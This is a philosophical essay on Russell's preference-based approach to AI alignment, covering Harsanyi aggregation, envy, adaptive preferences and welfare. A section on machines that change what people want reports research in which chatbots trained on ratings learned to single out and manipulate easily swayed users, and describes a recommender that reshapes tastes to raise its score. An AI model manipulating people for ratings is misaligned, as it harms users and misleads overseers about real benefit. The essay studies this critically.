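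Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) give the general rule in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another, when each person's prospects are judged by that person's own beliefs. To follow such a policy, the machine multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person assigned to what the machine has since observed. If the children start with equal weights and it rains, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so she counts nine times as much as he does. When everyone has the same beliefs, the weights stay in the same proportion and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

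The effect accumulates. Suppose the children make the same forecasts every day, and it rains on the first two days. Alice then counts 81 times as much as Bob. If the third day is sunny, as Bob predicted, she still counts nine times as much, so Robbie takes them to the movies.

Both children would have accepted this arrangement at the start, but each because of a belief the other thought was wrong. The philosopher Philippe Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity. A commenter on the forum post about Harsanyi suggests that a machine with better forecasts than anyone else's could estimate what people would want if they knew the true probabilities. Everyone would then have the same beliefs, and the weights would stay fixed.

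Being bad at predicting the weather does not make Bob's afternoon matter less, so the rule makes more sense as a way to reach agreement than as a measure of benefit. Reaching agreement was Critch's main reason for studying it. Critch and Russell hope that countries with different beliefs would rather share one powerful AI system on these terms than race to build their own.

### When people care about each other

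So far each person's utility has depended only on what happens to that person, but people also care about others. Russell models this with two equations, in which w is a person's own well-being and C is a caring factor:

U(Alice) = w(Alice) + C(Alice) × w(Bob)

U(Bob) = w(Bob) + C(Bob) × w(Alice)

Suppose that Alice is selfish, so her caring factor is 0, and that Bob's is 0.5. The sum of their utilities is then 1.5 × w(Alice) + w(Bob). Alice's well-being has more weight because it counts fully in her own utility and half in Bob's. If Robbie has 100 units of resources to divide, and each person's well-being is the logarithm of their share, the sum is greatest when Alice gets 60 and Bob gets 40.

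This looks unfair to Bob, who gets less because he is nicer. Russell replies that in this model Bob would be at peace with the result, and would even resist a transfer from Alice because it would make him less happy overall. That is wrong for the division Robbie chooses. This division maximizes the sum of their utilities, so a very small transfer leaves the sum unchanged. Alice is selfish, so she loses from the transfer, and Bob must gain what she loses, however much he cares about her. With the numbers above, moving one unit to Bob raises his utility from about 5.74 to 5.75. If he could choose the division, he would keep about 67 units and give her 33.

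The book's notes don't justify the remark. One is about people who care about each other's overall utility instead of each other's well-being, but if Alice is selfish, her overall utility is just her well-being. Others mention preferences about inequality, which would change the model, and arguments against policies that aim at equal outcomes. Russell would be right if Bob had divided the resources himself, and his example of a newborn daughter fits that case. A father who valued her well-being at twice his own would give her 67 units and refuse to take any back. Robbie, maximizing the sum of their utilities, would give her 75, and the father would want some returned.

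The complaint about unfairness therefore stands. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that including people's preferences about what others get is a form of double counting. If Robbie ignored those preferences, he would give Alice and Bob 50 units each. But he would then be maximizing well-being, whereas Russell's first principle requires him to maximize the realization of all human preferences.

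### Sadism, envy and interference

A caring factor can also be negative, so that Alice is happier when Bob is worse off, even if she gains nothing herself. Russell calls this negative altruism. Harsanyi wanted to exclude preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, because goodwill toward one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. Russell cautiously agrees, and in his lecture slides he proposes to "zero out" such preferences. This makes a large exception to Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, because the machine's designers decide which preferences count, even though each person is still the authority on what they want.

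Sadism is rare, but envy and pride are common. Russell retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and a child in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbor had lost his wife and all his children. Many goods, from expensive cars to Olympic medals, are valuable partly because other people don't have them, so one person can gain only if someone else loses.

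In a note, Russell adds envy E and pride P to the model, and Alice's utility becomes

(1 + E + P) × w(Alice) + (C − E − P) × w(Bob)

Suppose Alice's caring factor is 0.5 and her envy and pride add up to 0.25. Her utility is 1.25 × w(Alice) + 0.25 × w(Bob). Dividing by 1.25 gives w(Alice) + 0.2 × w(Bob), which is the utility of a second Alice with a caring factor of 0.2 and no envy or pride. The two Alices would make the same choice in every situation, so Robbie can't tell them apart by observing their choices. But he is supposed to treat them differently. Once he removes the envy and pride, the first Alice has a caring factor of 0.5 and the second has 0.2. If Bob is selfish, he should get 60 of the 100 units in the first case and about 55 in the second.

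Russell acknowledges that envy and caring are hard to separate, and he worries that pride may be essential to self-esteem. He notes that people usually envy what they can see, such as status and possessions, rather than well-being itself. This might help a machine detect envy, for example if Alice resents Bob's new car but not his good health.

Some preferences about other people's lives are not malicious. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, calls them nosy and uses an example of Sen's. A prude would most like nobody to read a certain book, but would rather read it himself than let his lewd neighbor read it. The neighbor would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each may decide about his own reading, the prude won't read the book and the neighbor will, though both would prefer that the prude read it instead.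 A machine that follows unanimous preferences must therefore sometimes overrule people about their own lives. Harsanyi's exclusion of malice does not prevent this, because neither man is malicious.

### Voting instead of adding

Adding utilities requires numbers that machines may not have. A company that trains a chatbot usually knows only which answers people ranked above others. Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all four of these conditions: it works for any set of rankings, it puts x above y when everyone does, it doesn't always follow the same person's ranking, and it ranks x against y using only how people rank those two.

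Every method therefore lacks some desirable property. In a Borda count, an option scores a point each time a voter ranks it above another option, so the result can depend on which other options are available. *Aggregation* reports that, under ideal conditions, direct preference optimization (a common way of training chatbots on people's comparisons) favors answers with high Borda scores. A company that uses it has in effect adopted a voting rule that ignores how strongly people feel, so three raters who slightly prefer one answer will outvote two who strongly prefer another.

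People can also mislead a machine that combines their preferences. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Russell and three colleagues study a robot that observes several people's choices and maximizes the sum of their payoffs. Each person has a reason to exaggerate their preferences, as tactical voters do. Exaggerating can mean making a choice that is bad for oneself, and the researchers examine how far this discourages people from doing it.

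In 2024 Russell co-wrote a position paper with Vincent Conitzer, Rachel Freedman and others, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They argue that developers who collect feedback from people who disagree are already making collective decisions, and should use what social choice theorists know about whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. The paper sets out a research program and leaves the choice of rule more open than *Human Compatible*, where Russell begins from the sum of utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and propose that the people affected negotiate an AI system's norms.

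### Animals and machines

All these methods need a list of whose preferences count, and Russell's first principle lists only humans. A machine would protect animals because people care about them, and only to that extent. In chapter 7, Russell argues that giving animals any further weight would mean building machines that care more about animals than humans do, which he finds hard to defend. He adds that machines with more foresight than humans would help people adopt better environmental policies, and that the machines will adapt if people come to care more about animals. In a note he warns that giving every animal equal weight would be catastrophic, since Antarctic krill outnumber people fifty thousand to one.

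Critics call this speciesism, the term the philosopher Peter Singer uses for discounting a being's interests because of its species. The point about krill counts against equal weights, but not against giving a pig or a chimpanzee some weight of its own. Russell's objection to the loyal robot also applies here. Robbie was dangerous to strangers because he cared about them only as much as Harriet did, and a machine loyal to humanity is dangerous to animals in the same way. Russell could answer that people won't build machines that work against their own preferences, much as they won't buy a robot that leaves for Somalia. That may be true of what people will accept, but it doesn't show that animals' interests matter less. A preference theory of welfare doesn't support counting only human preferences either, because a rat that avoids electric shocks has preferences too.

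The first principle also gives no weight to the machine's well-being, because in Russell's view machines have no right to objectives of their own. But Robbie, the robot in Russell's examples, ranks possible futures, and his choices may meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rational preferences better than those of Harriet, the human, do. If welfare consists in getting what one prefers, it is not obvious why Robbie has no welfare.

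One answer is that only conscious beings have welfare. This may well be right, but it adds a condition to the preference theory, and anyone who adds it has to explain why consciousness matters if welfare doesn't consist of pleasure and pain. Another answer is that only preferences about one's own life affect one's welfare. Robbie has no such preferences if his designers have succeeded, since he wants only for people to get what they want. Counting his preferences anyway would have the same effect as counting Bob's concern for Alice. Each loyal robot Harriet bought would add to the weight of her preferences, and the owner of a thousand robots would count for more than almost anyone else. But this answer covers only machines that turn out as Russell intends. If a machine came to want its own survival for its own sake, a preference theorist would have to appeal to something other than its preferences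 to deny that it had any welfare.

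## Is satisfying people's preferences the same as doing them good?

A fair way of combining preferences does people good only if each person gains from having their own preferences satisfied. Often people seem not to gain, as when they regret a purchase, feed an addiction or settle for less than they could have. Defenders of the preference theory of welfare usually answer by counting the preferences a person would have under better conditions, but then someone has to decide what the better conditions are.

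### Mistaken preferences

In chapter 9, Russell says he has avoided tasting durian, a fruit that some people consider the best in the world and others compare to sewage. He doesn't know which group he would join, and he can't find out by thinking about it. Many people know as little about the careers and partners they are choosing between. People can also be confidently wrong about what they would like. Harriet may refuse durian for years, sure that she would hate it, and then love it when someone slips some into her fruit salad.

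If Robbie found that her genes predisposed her to dislike the taste, he would be nearly certain of a preference she didn't know she had. By Russell's two-films test, what she accepts or refuses today is only evidence, and sometimes poor evidence, of what she prefers.

Harsanyi drew a similar distinction in an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. A person's manifest preferences are the ones that show in behavior, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi counts only true preferences. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for drug B because he wrongly believes it works better than drug A. Ron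 would want A if he knew the medical facts, so his doctor can say that B is bad for him by Ron's own standard.

Ron and his doctor both want him to recover. Addiction is a harder case, because a drug user may know all the facts and still be torn. Harsanyi answers that the user's own considered judgment determines his informed preference. If he decides to quit, and shows that he means it by seeking medical help, then quitting is his informed preference even on the days when he gives in. If he decides to continue, his informed preference is to continue. Most dying patients would presumably choose strong painkillers, but a general rule about pain would have been wrong for Freud, who refused them because he wanted to think clearly.

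Relying on informed preferences keeps the person's own standards but gives considerable power to whoever applies them. Harsanyi acknowledges that nobody can observe informed preferences, so a machine would have to estimate them. He also excludes preferences he calls spurious, such as a neurotic's compulsion to wash his hands, or a taste that people have talked themselves into because it is fashionable. A machine following that rule could disregard Harriet's love of opera if it decided she had talked herself into it for that reason.

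Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a person's preferences can't determine what counts as "full information" or which conditions distort a choice. If Harriet watched a slaughterhouse film, she might never want steak again. Someone would have to decide whether the film had informed her or merely upset her, and the answer would depend on whether they used her preferences from before or after she watched it.

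Russell suggests that a tactful Robbie could alert Harriet to her mistake about durian. She would still decide, and could test his estimate by trying the fruit. But this works only when she lacks information. Robbie can't help an addict who already knows the facts by telling them again, and if he acts on anything but what the addict says and does, he is relying on his own view of which of the addict's desires is the real one.

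### Choosing more pain

People can also prefer an experience that feels worse. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to hold one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C. The extra 30 seconds were still painful, though less so, but when the students had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 of them (69 percent) chose the longer one. In a second version of the experiment, 24 of 37 people did.

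The students had recorded their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. It was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, then fell by an average of 2.65 points as the water warmed in the long one. Kahneman and colleagues think people judge such episodes mainly by the worst moment and the last, and largely ignore how long they lasted. If those two moments count equally, the short trial scores 8.4 and the long one about 7, so the long one seems less bad. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly.

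Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the water. A preference theorist can agree, and treat the students like Ron. On average, they wrongly remembered the longer trial as causing less discomfort overall, and 15 of the 32 did not realize it had lasted longer.

Russell's more ambitious reply is that nothing requires people to value an experience by adding up its moments. Harriet might prefer five moments with pleasures of 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0 to five moments of 10 each, although the first sequence totals 40 and the second 50. AI researchers usually add up rewards, but they adopted the practice for mathematical convenience. Russell also points out that one wonderful day can sustain someone through years of drudgery, so a person who chooses by memory may be considering something that a moment-by-moment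 record omits.

This is convincing about a wedding day but less so about cold water. The students gave no sign of thinking that a better memory was worth the extra pain, and Kahneman and colleagues conclude that they simply disliked one memory less. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, considers a doctor who could prolong a painful procedure so that it ended more gently, which would make the patient suffer more but remember it as less bad. A preference theorist can tell her beforehand that the gentler ending means more pain overall and let her choose. If she still chooses it, a hedonist has to say that she has chosen badly, unless the better memory spares her some distress later.

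### Wanting only what one can get

Information does less to correct preferences that people have formed by giving up. In the same collection as Harsanyi's essay, the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. If only the fox's preferences count, he loses nothing by being kept from the grapes. Sen and Williams add in their introduction that someone living under a harsh regime may not have the courage to want freedom. By this measure, a machine that satisfied the modest wishes of deprived people would count as successful, even if they remained deprived.

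Contentment alone doesn't show that a preference is adaptive. Elster contrasts the fox in the fable of the sour grapes with Stoics and Buddhists, who deliberately train themselves to want less, and he regards their desires as their own. He also distinguishes adaptation from learning. A farmworker who doesn't want to move to the city may prefer it once he lives there. If he has learned something about city life, moving him back won't restore his old preference. If he has only got used to the city, moving him back will restore it, and neither preference is then much of a guide to where he would be better off.

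Elster suggests looking at what else people could do. If a woman could go to school but declines, her choice isn't resignation to the lack of a school. Robbie can apply this by widening people's options and seeing what they choose. In *If We Succeed*, Russell notes that a machine that had no information about someone's preferences would still act to give that person more options. But a machine that had observed years of contentment might be too certain of the person's preferences to do this.

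Trying every alternative also has a drawback, because some attachments depend on not having kept every option open. Elster says that people who grew up alternating between city and countryside would be better informed when they finally chose between them, but would have less character.

### Machines that change what people want

A machine scored on how well it satisfies people's preferences can raise its score by making people easier to please. Suppose that Harriet likes many kinds of film and would rate the best varied service a machine can offer at 6 out of 10 each year. The machine could instead show her only thrillers. She would rate the first year at 3, but by the end of it she would want nothing else and would rate each later year at 9. Over ten years, the varied service would earn 60 points and the thrillers would earn 3 + 9 × 9 = 84. But by her current preferences, Harriet would rate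 each of the ten years of thrillers at 3, for a total of 30.

Russell asks in *If We Succeed* whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. Doctors already face this problem, since people's wishes about end-of-life care often change dramatically once they are seriously ill. Harsanyi's later theory uses only the preferences a person has at present. That rules out the thrillers, but it also lets a 15-year-old's preferences govern plans for her life at 40, and it gives little guidance on newborns, who have hardly any preferences.

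Russell distinguishes updating a preference from changing it. Someone who tastes durian and likes it learns what she preferred all along, whereas someone who wants different things after brain surgery has had her preferences changed without learning anything about them. Russell sees no obvious rational basis for choosing to change one's preferences in this way, since someone who prefers A to B has no reason to go through an experience that would make her choose B. But a useful robot will inevitably affect people's preferences, because every experience does, and living with the robot is an experience.

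Russell proposes that machines learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about the processes that may change their preferences, not about the results. If Harriet says she wants to want less cake, she already prefers a future with less cake and needs help acting on that preference. But she might also think that travel, debate or solitary reflection would leave her with better preferences, without knowing what they would be. Russell calls such processes preference-neutral and compares them to experiments, whose results nobody knows in advance. He admits that some people will strongly disagree about which processes are neutral. Neutrality also isn't enough to make a process acceptable, since a blow to the head may have unpredictable effects too.

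If most young people who leave a strict religious community to travel become less devout, their parents can predict the direction of the change, so travel isn't neutral for them. Meta-preferences can also be adaptive. A woman whose community taught her to distrust outsiders may object to exactly the experiences that would let her judge its teaching. Russell sees a related difficulty in government "nudges", which steer people toward better choices about things like retirement saving. He thinks they go against preference autonomy because they rest on the assumption that everyone wants a longer and healthier life. He is more tempted by education that would make people more altruistic and less envious, but urges extreme caution.

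Micah Carroll, Russell and three colleagues study the problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, a person's reward function can change over time, and the machine's actions can affect it. They show that training methods that treat preferences as fixed can reward a machine for influencing people in ways they would not want. They then compare eight definitions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences change, and find that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the machine too cautious.

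Marcus Williams, Carroll and others later trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the rest normally. The manipulation earned good ratings and did not necessarily change anyone's lasting preferences, but a company that measured benefit by ratings would have counted it as an improvement.

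### Wanting good things for other people

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who is ill, hoping she recovers, and never hearing of her again. If she recovers years later, the hope is fulfilled, but it is hard to see how this makes the life of the person who hoped any better. Satisfying someone's preference to help another person at their own expense can even leave them worse off, as Ana would be if a machine gave her savings to her brother.

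Harsanyi insists that people genuinely care about others. He says parents who make sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's happiness, not for the pleasure of helping. He uses this against hedonists, but it also raises a problem for his own view. If a person's true interests are whatever she prefers when well informed, nobody can knowingly sacrifice her own interests, because whatever she knowingly chooses counts as best for her.

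*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that Harsanyi's reasoning should have led him back to happiness. It distinguishes the pleasure or distress people feel at how others are doing from a pure concern for others that doesn't affect how they themselves feel. Counting preferences that come from pure concern leads to the kind of double counting that Dworkin criticized.

One reply is that only preferences about a person's own life affect their welfare. This excludes preferences about the stranger, but it is harder to apply when a daughter's success is central to her father's life, or when a scientist cares most about a discovery that others complete after her death. Russell draws the line by defining intrinsic well-being in terms of qualities of a person's own life, such as shelter, warmth and safety, that are "desirable in themselves". This is close to an objective list theory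 of welfare, since a strict preference theorist would have to say that shelter is good for Ana because she wants it.

### Respect, reasons and incommensurable values

Other critics think preferences are the wrong place to start. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, considers a patient who refuses a treatment because she fears the pain, although she knows the treatment would be good for her overall. Wright says economic theory can only treat her refusal as a mistake that better information would correct. Followers of Immanuel Kant would say she knows what she ought to do and is giving in to fear. A machine that served her preferences might decide that she "really" wanted the treatment and force or trick her into it. A Kantian machine would respect her refusal first and then try to help her with the fear.

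Harsanyi's theory can account for the patient's fear, since her true preferences are those she would have in a suitable state of mind, but this gives the machine more reason to overrule her. Russell has a better reply, which is that the patient may have a strong preference against force and deception that Robbie must count, just as Harriet would object if a robot simply carried her to the top of Everest.

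Wright anticipates this and answers that the machine would then be handling her like a child who won't take her medicine. Whether the two machines act differently depends on how much being deceived matters to the patient. If the treatment is worth 50 to her and not being deceived is worth 60, both machines leave her alone. If not being deceived is worth 20, Robbie deceives her and the Kantian machine does not. Many people would side with the Kantian machine. But Wright has stipulated that the treatment would be good for the patient, so the case shows that respecting people can matter more than benefiting them, without supplying another account of benefit.

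Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, so preferences can't be basic. Edelman and colleagues give the example of someone who looks after her health so that she can be there for her children. A ranking shows that she prefers exercise to television, but not why. Russell could answer that a ranking of complete future lives includes the time she spends with her children. That is true in principle, but no machine will ever have such a ranking. If she injures her knee, an assistant given her reason for exercising can suggest another way to stay healthy.

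Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that expected utility theory requires only that preferences be consistent and gives no way to judge which are acceptable. When someone's preferences change, or differ between home and work, it is unclear what satisfying them would mean. Under the role-based standards they propose instead, a system advising Wright's patient could act like a good doctor by explaining the treatment, checking that she understood and accepting her answer, without working out what she truly preferred. Such standards seem a better guide to conduct than an estimate of her utility, though they leave open whether she is better off.

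In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues against the idea that a single utility function could represent what people care about. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. Suppose Ana is choosing between careers in law and music, and prefers neither. If they had equal utility for her, an extra $1,000 a year in law would make her prefer law. If she still prefers neither even with the extra money, no single number for each career can represent her attitude.

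Engineers can give a machine several scores instead of one and have it discard any option that another option beats on every score. Spizzirri replies that the machine must still choose among the remaining options. It can use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or keep asking people, though he thinks asking people is impractical on a large scale. A machine that used an objective list instead of preferences would face the same problem when choosing between Ana's friendships and her achievements. Incommensurable values are a strong reason to doubt that welfare is one number, and so to doubt sums of utilities. They are a weaker reason to doubt that Ana's preferences, where she has them, decide what is good for her. Where she has none, Robbie can leave the choice to her.

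### Who would write the list?

Preferences are appealing partly because engineers who use them don't have to say what is good for anyone. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues' *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examines 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. Russell, like Harsanyi, relies on preferences as a matter of principle. De Vita's *Individual preferences and social justice* criticizes Harsanyi's principle and argues for comparing people's well-being by a standard that doesn't depend on their attitudes. Such a standard could count the lack of a school as a loss to a woman who has learned not to want one.

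The usual defense of preferences is that someone would have to write any other standard. A company that built a list of goods into its machines would be deciding how millions of people should live, and a list that ranked relief from pain above clear thought would have been wrong for Freud. This is a good reason to distrust lists, but preference theorists have to make similar decisions about which facts a person needs, which emotions distort a choice, which processes are neutral and whether malice counts. Edelman and colleagues think machines could distinguish values from cravings without imposing one view of a good life, though they describe such methods as still mostly theoretical. A list need not be paternalistic either, since it could include running one's own life as a good.

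The two approaches still treat disagreement differently. If Harriet has the facts, has thought carefully and says that achievement doesn't make her life better, Harsanyi has to accept it. Someone with a list can tell her that she is wrong. Most people would rather live with machines that followed Harsanyi's approach, given how often confident authorities have been mistaken about what is good for others. That is a reason to let Harriet decide, but she may still be wrong about what is good for her.
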